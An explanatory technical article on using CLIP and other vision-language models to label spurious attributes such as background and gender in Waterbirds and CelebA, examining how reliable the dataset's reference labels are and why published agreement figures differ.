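# Vision-language models as annotators of spurious group labels

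## Group labels and how a vision-language model assigns them

Vision-language models are neural networks that relate images to text. Given a photograph and a few short descriptions, such a model can score how well each description fits, and researchers use the best-fitting description as the photograph's label. These labels can be used to audit image classifiers. A classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds may be responding to the water behind the bird, and a classifier for hair colour may be responding to signs of a person's gender. To check, an auditor has to compare the classifier's accuracy across backgrounds, or between men and women, which requires knowing the background or gender in every test image. Many datasets don't record this information, and hiring people to add it is expensive.

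### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy barely reflects this kind of failure because the pictures that would expose it are rare. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network (a ResNet-50) to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. The same kind of network, trained to classify hair colour in pictures of celebrity faces, averaged 94.8% and scored 41.1% on its worst group.

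A few definitions make this precise. A *spurious attribute* is a property of an image, such as background or gender, that goes with the class in the data but does not define it. A *group* consists of all images that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, for example waterbirds on land. Two classes and two attribute values give four groups. A *minority group* is one in which the usual pairing of class and attribute breaks down, so that it has few images. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where a model does worst:

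$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier under audit (the *audited model*), $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$, and the sum counts the images in that group that $f$ classifies correctly.

The bird pictures come from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built for this purpose. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a classifier that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would have 98.8% accuracy on this set.

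For the validation and test sets, the builders split each class evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare combinations have enough images for a stable estimate. When they report average accuracy, they weight each test group by its share of the training set, so the average can be 97.3% even when accuracy on a rare group is 60%. Sagawa and colleagues point out that an auditor of a real system usually can't arrange such a test set.

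CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for many facial attributes, is closer to the ordinary situation. Here, the class is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (less than 1%) show blond men, and researchers cannot make more by pasting images together. Both datasets provide the attribute value with each image. This value is called a *reference label*, and it can be wrong.

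Each added spurious attribute multiplies the number of groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) gives the total as the number of classes times the number of values of each spurious attribute. With two classes, two attributes with two values each make eight groups, and five such attributes make 64. Each added attribute needs its own labels and spreads the same images over more groups, so the smallest groups soon become too small to measure.

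Group labels are also used in training. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, trains a classifier to minimise the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues found that it worked well on large networks only when they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

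### How CLIP labels an image

Most of this work uses OpenAI's CLIP as its *annotator model*, the model that assigns the attribute values. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Training processes 32,768 pairs at a time and adjusts the encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own text, and away from the vectors of all the other texts in the batch. *Cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

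CLIP can classify images into categories it wasn't trained to classify, which is called *zero-shot* classification. The user writes one prompt for each possible answer, and CLIP's encoders are used to measure how similar the image is to each prompt. Radford and colleagues recommend a short sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." over a single word, because single words are rare in CLIP's training texts and many are ambiguous (a crane can be a bird or a machine). Averaging the vectors of many differently worded prompts raised accuracy further on most of their datasets.

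To get group labels, one writes prompts for the attribute. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, set out the procedure as a formula. Let $x$ be the image, $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ the prompts for the attribute values $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, and $I$ and $T$ the image and text encoders. Then

$$s_i=\frac{I(x)\cdot T(t_i)}{\|I(x)\|\,\|T(t_i)\|},\qquad P(a_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

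The left-hand expression is the cosine similarity, and the right-hand one is a *softmax*, which turns the similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1. The *temperature* $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The *hard label* is the attribute value with the largest $P$, and the *soft label* is the whole set of values $P(a_i\mid x)$. Both are *model-made labels*, which papers often call "pseudo-labels".

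*Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) uses two prompts for Waterbirds: "Bird in front of a forest." and "Bird in front of water." Suppose a picture of a gull in front of a forest has a similarity of 0.26 to the forest prompt and 0.24 to the water prompt (the numbers are invented). With two prompts, the softmax depends only on the difference between the similarities, here 0.02, and gives the following.

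| Temperature | Soft label: forest | Soft label: water | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | forest |
| 0.01 | 88.1% | 11.9% | forest |
| 0.07 | 57.1% | 42.9% | forest |
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% | forest |

The hard label never changes, since dividing both similarities by the same positive number can't reverse their order. The soft label for the same picture ranges from near certainty to about 50%. So 88.1% is not necessarily the chance that the background is a forest, and only a comparison with reference labels could show how close it is. The two middle rows use temperatures from CLIP's training. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, let training adjust it, and kept it from falling below the equivalent of 0.01.

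In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a temperature of 30 in a formula that divides by it. Dividing by 30 would give the gull a 50.02% probability of forest. They probably meant to multiply by 30, which gives about 65%. Their group labels are the same either way, because they assign each image to the most similar prompt.

The last step combines the attribute with the class, which the dataset already supplies. The gull is a waterbird, so its hard label puts it in the group "waterbirds on land". Its soft label at a temperature of 0.01 puts it 88% in that group, 12% in "waterbirds on water", and 0% in either landbird group. An error by the annotator model can therefore move an image only between groups of the same class.

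Ghosal and Li prefer soft labels because some Waterbirds backgrounds contain both land and water, which a hard label can't record. They measure a group's size by adding up the memberships of all images, so the gull counts as 0.88 of a waterbird on land. An auditor could compute group accuracy with the same weights, but the result would depend on the temperature. At a very high temperature, every waterbird counts half towards each background, so both waterbird groups have the same measured accuracy, which hides any real gap between them.

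Ghosal and Li claim that no earlier work had explored CLIP for labelling groups. They also claim, "to the best of our knowledge", to be the first to use group probabilities instead of hard membership. Their main experiments use a different annotator, a small classifier that they trained on images with reference labels for the attribute. CLIP appears in an appendix as the option that needs no such images. Labelling Waterbirds took them 0.2 hours with CLIP, compared with 7.3 hours with a semi-supervised method that has to train a network first.

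Attributes that are either present or absent need a slightly different pair of prompts. *A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) describes using CLIP to label 40 CelebA attributes with two templates, a photo of a person "with" the attribute and one "without" it. The templates don't work for an attribute like "No Beard", so someone has to write those prompts by hand.

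### Questions and captions instead of similarities

A more direct approach is for the auditor to question a generative model such as GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that produces text from images and text. Setlur and colleagues did this with 2,400 chest X-rays. The class was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the spurious attribute was a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the tube and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

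Their question is several paragraphs long. It tells the model to look for any tubes and describe where they are, lists other names for a chest drain, explains where the tube enters the chest and which way it points in different conditions, and asks for a rationale followed by Yes or No. It also says twice that the answer is not for medical diagnosis, presumably to prevent a refusal. A question this long would not fit into a CLIP prompt, since Radford and colleagues capped CLIP's text input at 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). So a generative model can work from a definition of the attribute, while CLIP has only a short phrase to match. But the generative model's final answer is a single word, which is a hard label. To get a soft label, the auditor would have to repeat the question many times or use the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No".

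Group labels can also come indirectly from captions. A captioning model writes a free description of each image, and a word search or a language model then looks for terms such as "beach" or "forest". The auditor can choose the terms after the captions are written. But a caption may not mention the background, as in "a gull with its wings spread", and the auditor must then either drop the image or guess. CLIP with two prompts always returns an answer, even when neither fits. It labels a bird against an empty sky as land or water because the softmax divides all the probability between the two prompts.

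### Attribute or class, audit or training

CLIP's own spurious correlations don't rule it out as a source of group labels, because labelling the attribute is a different task from predicting the class. The background can mislead CLIP when the prompts name kinds of bird, but it is the thing to recognise when the prompts name backgrounds. Setlur and colleagues found that CLIP does much better on the attribute than on the class in the groups where it does worst. They also tried prompts that name both, such as "This is the image of a waterbird in front of forest.", but these did not make the class predictions more robust. *PerceptionCLIP* (2023) instead has CLIP infer the context first, for instance that the background is grass, and then predict the class given that context. There the attribute is only a means to a better class prediction, whereas in an audit the class is already known and the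 annotator model only has to supply the attribute.

Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task, not the picture. In CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues treat hair colour as the class and gender as the spurious attribute, while Setlur and colleagues do the reverse. A figure for how well CLIP labels "the spurious attribute" on CelebA may therefore refer to either one, so comparing papers requires checking which attribute each figure refers to.

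Rough group labels may be good enough for training with a method such as group DRO, and the researcher can then test the finished classifier on images with reference labels. In a side experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with the attribute "Wearing Lipstick" and also gave group DRO four attributes unrelated to the problem, such as eyeglasses and smiling. The classifier still reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% with ordinary training.

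An audit has no such later check. If the annotator model puts the wrong images into "waterbirds on land", the auditor reports the accuracy on those images as the group's accuracy. Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4V to label the drains in the chest X-rays because no public labels existed, and they expected its answers to contain errors. I think this makes auditing the more demanding use, even though most published work on model-made group labels is about training. Some methods use the labels for another purpose. TIE*, a 2025 method by Lu, Chai and Wang that *SAGE* (2025) includes as a baseline, infers the attribute from prompts and then removes its influence from CLIP's image vectors.

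### The attribute needs a name

This approach requires someone to already suspect a particular attribute, such as the background, gender or a chest drain. Jiang and colleagues call such attributes "predefined", and Setlur and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations. Other methods don't need a named attribute. Some cluster the images by their vectors, and others treat the images that an ordinary classifier gets wrong as the minority group. Jiang and colleagues argue that the resulting groups need not correspond to any particular attribute, so an auditor who finds a gap between them still doesn't know what the classifier relies on.

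A language model can propose candidate attributes instead of a person, but the attributes still have to be named. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) notes that most existing methods for removing such biases need the practitioner or a language model to specify the attribute, and proposes one that does not. That method may help with repairing a model, but an audit with CLIP can find only what its prompts cover. For example, a classifier that ignores the background but relies on a photographer's watermark could show no gap in a background audit.

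## What the reference labels are and how reliable they are

Researchers usually judge CLIP's group labels by how often they match a dataset's reference labels. This *agreement* measures CLIP's accuracy only if the reference labels are *correct*, meaning that they describe what the pictures show. Some attributes also have poor *reproducibility*, meaning that two people who label the same pictures independently often disagree, and the correct label may then be unclear.

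People can agree closely on an attribute even when many of its labels in the dataset are wrong. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label 1,000 faces for "Mouth Slightly Open", one of CelebA's 40 attributes, and they disagreed on only 17. Yet 20.9% of the dataset's "false" labels for the attribute were wrong, compared with 1.6% of the "true" ones. (The paper's abstract swaps the two rates, but its results and discussion both give them in this order.) Wu and colleagues then corrected the attribute across the dataset, partly by hand and partly with classifiers. A network trained on the original labels matched 94.2% of the original test labels but only 85.2% of the corrected ones. The same kind of network reached 95.2% when trained and tested on corrected labels. So part of the first network's 94.2% came from reproducing mistakes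 in the original labels.

### Waterbirds: a label from the construction

*Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how each Waterbirds image gets its background label from the category of its background photograph in Places, the scene collection used to build the dataset. Nobody chose the label by looking at the finished image. The class label likewise follows from the bird's species.

The label should contain hardly any errors as a record of where each background came from. It may not match what a person would see, however, because some backgrounds are mixed, as Ghosal and Li point out. A photograph of a lake often includes the shore, and the pasted bird may cover much of the water, but the label is still "water". If CLIP answers "land", that counts as an error, even though some people would give the same answer. The correct label depends on whether the question is which category the photograph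 came from, whether any water is visible, or what fills most of the picture. The reference label records only the category. An auditor wants to know what the classifier could be responding to, which in a mixed scene could be either land or water.

Some of the background photographs in Waterbirds already contain birds. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, rebuilt the dataset without these photographs to remove what they call label noise, but they don't say how many they discarded. The extra birds can make the class label ambiguous, though the background label stays correct. If a sparrow is pasted onto an ocean with gulls, the picture shows both a landbird and waterbirds, but a classifier that answers "waterbird" counts as wrong. The auditor would then attribute the error to the water background, when the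 gulls may have caused it. Ocean photographs probably contain waterbirds more often than forest photographs do, so this should mostly affect landbirds on water, which are a minority group. Rebuilding the dataset removes the problem, but it also changes the images, so accuracies on the new version aren't strictly comparable with those on the original.

### CelebA: a label from people's judgement

CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with attributes labelled by humans. Its creators say only that "a professional labeling company" did the labelling. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out that the documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels, how they resolved ambiguous cases or how consistently they applied the categories. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a later description of the labellers as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland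 China over three months. If that is right, each labeller made about 160,000 judgements on average, or more if they labelled any pictures twice. The description doesn't include the company's instructions on what to count as blond.

Wu and colleagues had no protocol to examine, so they tested the labels directly. The table gives their results for the two attributes that define the usual CelebA groups, with the mouth attribute for comparison.

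| Check | Male | Blond Hair | Mouth Slightly Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images on which two new annotators disagreed, out of 1,000 | 23 | 101 | 17 |
| Duplicate pairs with conflicting CelebA labels, out of 5,068 | 12 | 112 | 178 |
| CelebA "true" labels found wrong | 4.2% | not audited | 1.6% |
| CelebA "false" labels found wrong | 0.18% | not audited | 20.9% |

The top row measures reproducibility without using CelebA's own labels. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen images. They worked from cropped faces, which may have made hair colour harder to judge, but some disagreements came from loose definitions. The annotators differed on eyeglasses in three images, all of people who had pushed their glasses up onto their heads. They disagreed on high cheekbones in 512 images, about as many as random guessing would produce.

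Duplicate images show how consistently the company labeled CelebA. The images come from the web, where the same photograph often appears several times with different brightness or other edits. Wu and colleagues used face recognition software to find likely copies among the images of each person, then inspected the pairs and kept only the true copies. Two copies of a picture should have the same labels, so at least one label in every conflicting pair is wrong.

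The bottom two rows come closest to measuring correctness. Two people independently labelled at least 500 images for each value of an attribute, settled their disagreements, and compared the result with CelebA's label. Wu and colleagues did this only for the 12 attributes on which the annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, which excluded Blond Hair (89.9%).

In the usual CelebA task, the class (hair colour) is therefore less reproducible than the spurious attribute (gender). Setlur and colleagues reverse the two roles, so an annotator model has to supply hair colour. A model that matched 95% of CelebA's hair labels would agree with them more often than Wu's two annotators agreed with each other. It would be hard to tell whether the last few percentage points came from recognising hair colour better or from imitating the company's labelling habits better.

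Other checks of these two attributes are smaller or vaguer. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, asked three people to judge 50 "true" and 50 "false" images per attribute. They found no errors for Male and six for Blond Hair, three in each set of 50, and they advise treating the results only as indicators. Finding no errors for Male is consistent with the 4.2% that Wu and colleagues found, because at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no errors about one time in eight. Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, checked CelebA images by hand and report that labels such as gender and age are often wrong. They give no rate, and their printed example concerns pale skin. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), which uses the blond-hair task, describes the labels as known to be inconsistent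 and partly inaccurate.

*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues, 2022) reports a much higher figure, 15%. The researchers looked carefully at 100 random images and judged 15 of them to be mislabelled, which leaves a plausible range of about 9% to 23%. Separately, they ranked the images by how suspect their labels were, using *confident learning*, the method the paper is about. It flags a label as suspect when a trained classifier's predictions contradict it, and 67 of the 100 most suspect images had errors.

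The 15% is also the share of images with at least one wrong tag, so the error rate for a single tag would normally be lower. The text names five tags (necklace, necktie, eyeglasses, no beard and smiling), and neither gender nor hair colour is among them. Much of the error came from "No Beard", which is missing from many images of people without beards. Wu and colleagues found the same fault when they audited that attribute. The figure is a good reason to distrust CelebA's labels in general, but it can't be used as an error rate for the groups in an audit.

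A face with an ambiguous gender presentation is hard for all of these checks. CelebA allows only true or false. When Wu and colleagues corrected the mouth labels, they added a third value for images in which the mouth isn't visible, but people can see an ambiguous face clearly and still disagree about its gender. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* stresses that the label records how somebody classified a person's appearance. Dooley and colleagues instead relabelled gender from the celebrities' public statements and pronouns, and used appearance only when they could find neither. The two procedures can give different labels for the same photograph even if neither labeller makes a mistake. If CLIP disagrees with CelebA about such a face, the disagreement alone doesn't show that CLIP is wrong.

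### How many of the "blond men" are women?

The effect of a 4.2% error rate on the smallest group depends on how the errors arise. The training set has 1,387 images labelled as blond men. If 4.2% of these labels are wrong, the same rate as for men in general, about 58 of the images show women. The group's measured accuracy could be off by at most about 4 percentage points.

That calculation assumes that the share of wrong labels is the same for blond "men" as for other "men". Suppose instead that labellers sometimes mistakenly marked women as male, regardless of hair colour. These women would be blond as often as women in general, and in CelebA blond hair is far more common among women than among men. Going by the proportions in Wu's duplicates, about 70,000 training images have the label male, and about a quarter of the women are blond. An error rate of 4.2% would put roughly 2,900 women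 among the men, and more than 700 of them would be blond, making up about half of the "blond men".

The duplicates make this unlikely. A labeller who mislabels one copy of a picture by accident will usually get the other copy right, so accidents should produce pairs with conflicting labels. At the error rates from the audit, there would be about 190 such pairs, but Wu and colleagues found 12. Even if all 12 involve a woman marked as male, accidents affect less than 0.3% of the male labels. By the same calculation, the blond men include fewer than 50 women, or about 3% of the group.

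If the 4.2% is roughly right, most of the wrong labels must be errors that recur when the same face comes up again. For instance, labellers might take a woman with very short hair for a man both times. Comparing duplicates can't reveal these errors, and it can miss many of them. At the mouth attribute's audited error rates, about 960 pairs would conflict if the errors were accidental, but only 178 did. The company may also have assigned gender once per celebrity instead of once per picture, in which case even an accidental error would repeat across copies. It is unknown whether recurring errors are more or less common among blond women.

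Labeling errors also leave some blond men out of the group. Well over 20,000 training images are labeled blond and female, and if 0.18% of them show men, around 40 blond men are missing. This estimate is very rough because the 0.18% comes from one wrong label among 563.

Errors in the hair colour labels could matter more. If just 1% of the images labelled male show a blond man whom CelebA records as not blond, the group of blond men is missing 700 images, half as many as it contains. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports that, on inspection, many of the images that a fairly robust classifier (89% worst-group accuracy) got wrong showed blond people labelled "non-blond". An audit would count those images against the classifier even though its answers were right.

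That inspection is the closest to a recheck of the hair-colour groups, but it covered a classifier's mistakes and didn't produce an error rate. No one appears to have published a recheck of the pictures labelled as blond men. At a minute per picture, one person could check all 1,387 in about three working days.

### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can also mislead when the reference labels are perfect. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so a program that answered "water" for every waterbird would agree with 95% of the labels and never find a waterbird on land. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this kind of agreement:

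$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated but each kept its own proportions of "land" and "water". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

This example uses 1,000 waterbird images, with land and water backgrounds in the same proportions as in the training set, and invented answers from an annotator model that identifies a few of the land backgrounds.

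| | Model: land | Model: water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: land | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Reference: water | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The model and the reference agree on 950 images, so $p_o=0.95$. By chance, both would label $0.05\times0.01=0.0005$ of the images "land" and $0.95\times0.99=0.9405$ "water", so $p_e=0.941$. Kappa is therefore $0.009/0.059$, or about 0.15. The model finds only 5 of the 50 waterbirds on land, and half of the images it places in that group don't belong there. In the Waterbirds test set, where half of the waterbirds are on land, $p_e$ would be 0.5, and the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

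Wu and colleagues make a similar correction for their duplicates. They divide the number of conflicting pairs by the number expected from random labels with the same overall frequencies. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives a statistic similar to kappa. For "Blurry", which is true of only 3% of the duplicate images, the labels agree in 97.0% of pairs, but the corrected value is 0.47. Some of these conflicts may not be errors, because two copies of a picture can differ in blur. "Blond Hair" has almost the same raw agreement, 97.8%, but a corrected value of 0.92.

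Kappa doesn't correct for shared mistakes. Two annotators who apply the same wrong definition of an open mouth have a kappa of 1. But kappa does allow a fairer comparison of agreement on gender and hair colour than raw percentages do. Wu and colleagues don't report how many faces each of their two annotators marked as male or blond. If the shares were the same as among the duplicates (44% male and 16% blond), their 97.7% agreement on gender would correspond to a kappa of about 0.95, and their 89.9% agreement on blond hair to about 0.62.

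## How often model-made labels match the reference labels

CLIP's gender labels for CelebA almost always match the dataset's labels. Its background labels for Waterbirds match well on average, but published agreement for the worst group ranges from 68% to 91%. All these figures are raw percentages, so chance agreement and errors in the reference labels also affect them.

Images that share a class and an attribute value form a group. Agreement within a group, also called the group's *recall*, is the share of the group's images, as defined by the reference labels, that the annotator model also places in the group. *Worst-group agreement* is the lowest agreement in any group.

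### The published figures

Three papers report how often labels made by CLIP with prompts match the reference labels. One of them also covers MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photos in which the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors.

| Source | CLIP image encoder | Prompts for the attribute | Data split | Agreement with reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and Li | not stated | not stated for Waterbirds | not stated | Waterbirds: landbirds on land 97.3%, landbirds on water 88.6%, waterbirds on land 83.9%, waterbirds on water 98.3% |
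| Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | "Bird in front of water." / "Bird in front of a forest." | not stated | Waterbirds: average 96.33%, worst group 90.55% |
| Setlur and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | not stated | not stated | CelebA: average 99.15%, worst group 95.01% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | "a photo of a bird" followed by "in a forest" or "on water" | not stated | Worst group: Waterbirds 72.0%, CelebA 97.1%, MetaShift 85.3% |
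| Jiang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | the same | not stated | Worst group: Waterbirds 68.1%, CelebA 95.8%, MetaShift 84.9% |

The bird prompts of Jiang and colleagues apply only to Waterbirds. A ViT, or vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches. In the name ViT-L/14, L stands for "large" and 14 is the width of a patch in pixels. ResNet-50 is an older, smaller network. Setlur and colleagues name ViT-L/14 in one place and ViT-L/16 in another, but OpenAI released no ViT-L/16 CLIP model, so "16" is probably a typo.

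Ghosal and Li also labelled gender in CelebA, using the prompts "male" and "female". They say the agreement is on par with a semi-supervised method's but give no numbers. Setlur and colleagues give no agreement figure for GPT-4V's chest-drain labels either. The figures in the table therefore apply only to CLIP, and a generative model could do better or worse.

The average depends on how the groups are weighted. Ghosal and Li's four percentages average 92.0% if every group counts equally and 97.0% if each group is weighted by its size in the training set. The second average is higher because the two groups that CLIP labels best contain 95% of the images. Setlur and colleagues define the average over the whole data distribution in one place and "across groups" in another, so their 96.33% could be either kind.

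If Ghosal and Li's percentages describe the training set, CLIP's background labels match the reference labels for 97.6% of waterbirds and 96.9% of landbirds. Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) is then only about 0.76 for waterbirds and 0.72 for landbirds.

### CelebA: gender or hair colour?

Setlur and colleagues describe gender as the class in their CelebA experiment and hair colour as the spurious attribute. If that description is correct, their 99.15% figure measures agreement on hair colour. But their other results suggest that they swapped the two in the description and ran the usual task, with hair colour as the class and gender as the spurious attribute.

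They report that CLIP predicts the class with an average accuracy of 81.11%, which suggests that the class is hair colour. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) found almost the same accuracy for hair colour, 81.20%, with the same type of encoder. The figure would be oddly low for gender, which CLIP labels correctly at least 95.8% of the time in every group according to Jiang and colleagues. An ordinary trained classifier in the experiment by Setlur and colleagues averaged 94.96% accuracy and fell to 54.84% on its worst group, and Ghosal and Li quote similar figures for hair colour, 95.6% and 47.2%. Agreement of 99.15% on hair colour would also be hard to believe, because two human annotators agreed on blond hair only 89.9% of the time.

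So the 99.15% and 95.01% are best read as agreement on gender, and are consistent with the worst-group figures of 97.1% and 95.8% from Jiang and colleagues. If about 4% of CelebA's "male" labels are wrong, as the audit by Wu and colleagues found, someone who labelled every face correctly would disagree with the dataset on about 4% of the images labelled male. A model that scored much higher than the figures above would probably be repeating some of the dataset's mistakes.

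The group with the lowest agreement, 95.01%, was probably not the blond men, although they are the smallest group. No whole number of matching labels gives 95.01% for the blond men in CelebA's training, validation or test set (1,387, 182 and 180 images). In the test set, for example, 171 matches would give 95.00% and 172 would give 95.56%.

### Why Waterbirds has three different worst-group figures

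The Waterbirds results are harder to reconcile. Worst-group agreement is 90.55% for Setlur and colleagues, 83.9% for Ghosal and Li, and 72.0% for Jiang and colleagues with their better encoder. These results leave it unclear whether an auditor using CLIP should expect about one wrong label in ten or nearly three in ten in the worst group.

The highest and lowest figures both come from a ViT-L/14, so the size of the encoder doesn't explain the gap between them. But the name can refer to more than one model, because different organisations have trained CLIP models of this design on different data. Setlur and colleagues cite models from two such projects. Results also differ for classifying the birds themselves, a task that is easier to compare across the papers. For CLIP with a ViT-L/14, Setlur and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 59.38% on that task, Jiang and colleagues report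 43.2% and Lu and colleagues report 31.93%. Something other than the background prompts must therefore differ between these experiments, such as the model's weights, the prompts for the birds or the image preparation.

Both known pairs of background prompts mention a bird, so that can't explain the difference in results. Both also contrast a forest with water, but they use different prepositions. "In front of water" describes the background, while "on water" describes where the bird is. A gull flying over the sea fits only the first description. This could lower Jiang and colleagues' agreement with the reference labels on waterbirds with water backgrounds, which ought to be an easy group.

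The whole-number check gives some evidence about which images each paper used. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water.

- **Ghosal and Li:** 83.9% is 47 of 56, and 88.6% is 163 of 184. They tested four other labelling methods as well, and all four of their percentages for waterbirds on land also correspond to whole numbers out of 56, if two of them were cut off after the first decimal instead of rounded. They probably used the training set.
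- **Setlur and colleagues:** 90.55% matches no group in the training set. It does match 2,042 of 2,255, and the test set has 2,255 landbirds on each background. This suggests that they used the test set and that their worst group consisted of landbirds.
- **Jiang and colleagues:** They compared CLIP with two methods that don't use prompts, and the four Waterbirds figures for those methods are 10, 9, 32 and 3 out of 56. CLIP's 72.0% and 68.1% can't be shares of either 56 or 184 images.

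The last point means that either Jiang and colleagues tested CLIP on different images from the other methods, or they used the training set throughout and CLIP did worst on one of the two large groups, where birds appear on their usual background. The second possibility would fit the problem with "on water", but it is only a guess. If it is right, the three papers' worst-group figures may be for three different groups.

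Chance also affects the measured agreement when the group is this small. With 47 matches in 56 images, the expected agreement on similar images is anywhere from about 72% to 91%. That range covers nearly the whole spread of the papers' results. An estimate from the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points.

The published details are not enough to determine how much of the difference comes from the wording, the weights or the images. Someone could find out in an afternoon by running both pairs of prompts through the same model on the same images. Without that test, it would be a mistake to treat any one of the three figures as CLIP's error rate on backgrounds.

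### How much the wording matters

Lu and colleagues offer indirect evidence about wording. To remove the influence of background $a$ before CLIP classifies the bird, their method, TIE, takes the vector $v_a$ of the matching background prompt, scaled to length 1, and subtracts a multiple of it from the image's vector $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h-\lambda_a v_a$$

The number $\lambda_a$ is the average of $h\cdot v_a$ over the images with that background. The subtraction needs a background label for every image. TIE uses the reference labels, and its variant TIE* uses labels from CLIP. The two are otherwise the same, so the drop in bird accuracy from TIE to TIE* reflects the errors in CLIP's labels.

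| CLIP image encoder or other model | Background prompt | Worst-group accuracy on birds, reference labels | With CLIP-style labels | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | the background alone, with no sentence | 71.04% | 56.14% | 14.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | "a photo with a water background" | 71.35% | 61.24% | 10.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | "A photo with a spurious feature," followed by the background | 69.63% | 67.60% | 2.0 |
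| ViT-L/14 | "a photo with a water background" | 78.82% | 61.60% | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50 | "a photo with a water background" | 52.96% | 34.11% | 18.9 |

The first three rows differ only in the wording of the prompts, and each water prompt has a matching one for land. With reference labels, accuracy varies by less than 2 points across the three wordings, so the direction $v_a$ works about equally well for all of them. With CLIP's own labels, accuracy varies by more than 11 points, and most of that variation must come from how well each prompt labels the backgrounds. The most successful wording calls the background "a spurious feature", a phrase few people would have written.

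These drops can't be converted into rates of agreement, but they do seem to follow label quality. Lu and colleagues also trained a small network on 100 to 1,000 images with reference background labels and used its labels in place of CLIP's. Worst-group accuracy on the birds rose almost linearly with the accuracy of the network's labels.

On CelebA, the same comparison gives a drop of 0.02 points with two of the encoders and 2.6 points with the ViT-L/14. The prompts were the single words "female" and "male". So a single word was enough for gender, which CLIP nearly always labels correctly anyway, but was the worst choice for backgrounds.

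Lu and colleagues also tried broader and narrower words. Replacing "water" and "land" with the more general "fluid" and "ground" made the results much worse. They recommend naming the attribute itself or more specific examples, such as a lake or a river, inside a phrase like "a photo with". This is sensible advice, but the table shows that two reasonable phrases can give quite different labels, and an auditor can't tell which is better without some reference labels.

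### Prompts for something that isn't there

The usual prompts for an attribute that may be absent, such as glasses, are "a person with glasses" and "a person without glasses". These prompts are poorly suited to a model that works by similarity, because both mention glasses and so both may be more similar to a picture of someone wearing them than to a picture of a bare face. The label depends on how the word "without" changes the text vector. CLIP learned from texts found with images on the internet, which mostly describe what is in the picture, so it had few examples of text describing absences. Describing the alternative in positive terms, such as "clean-shaven" instead of "without a beard", can avoid the problem, but many attributes have no such opposite.

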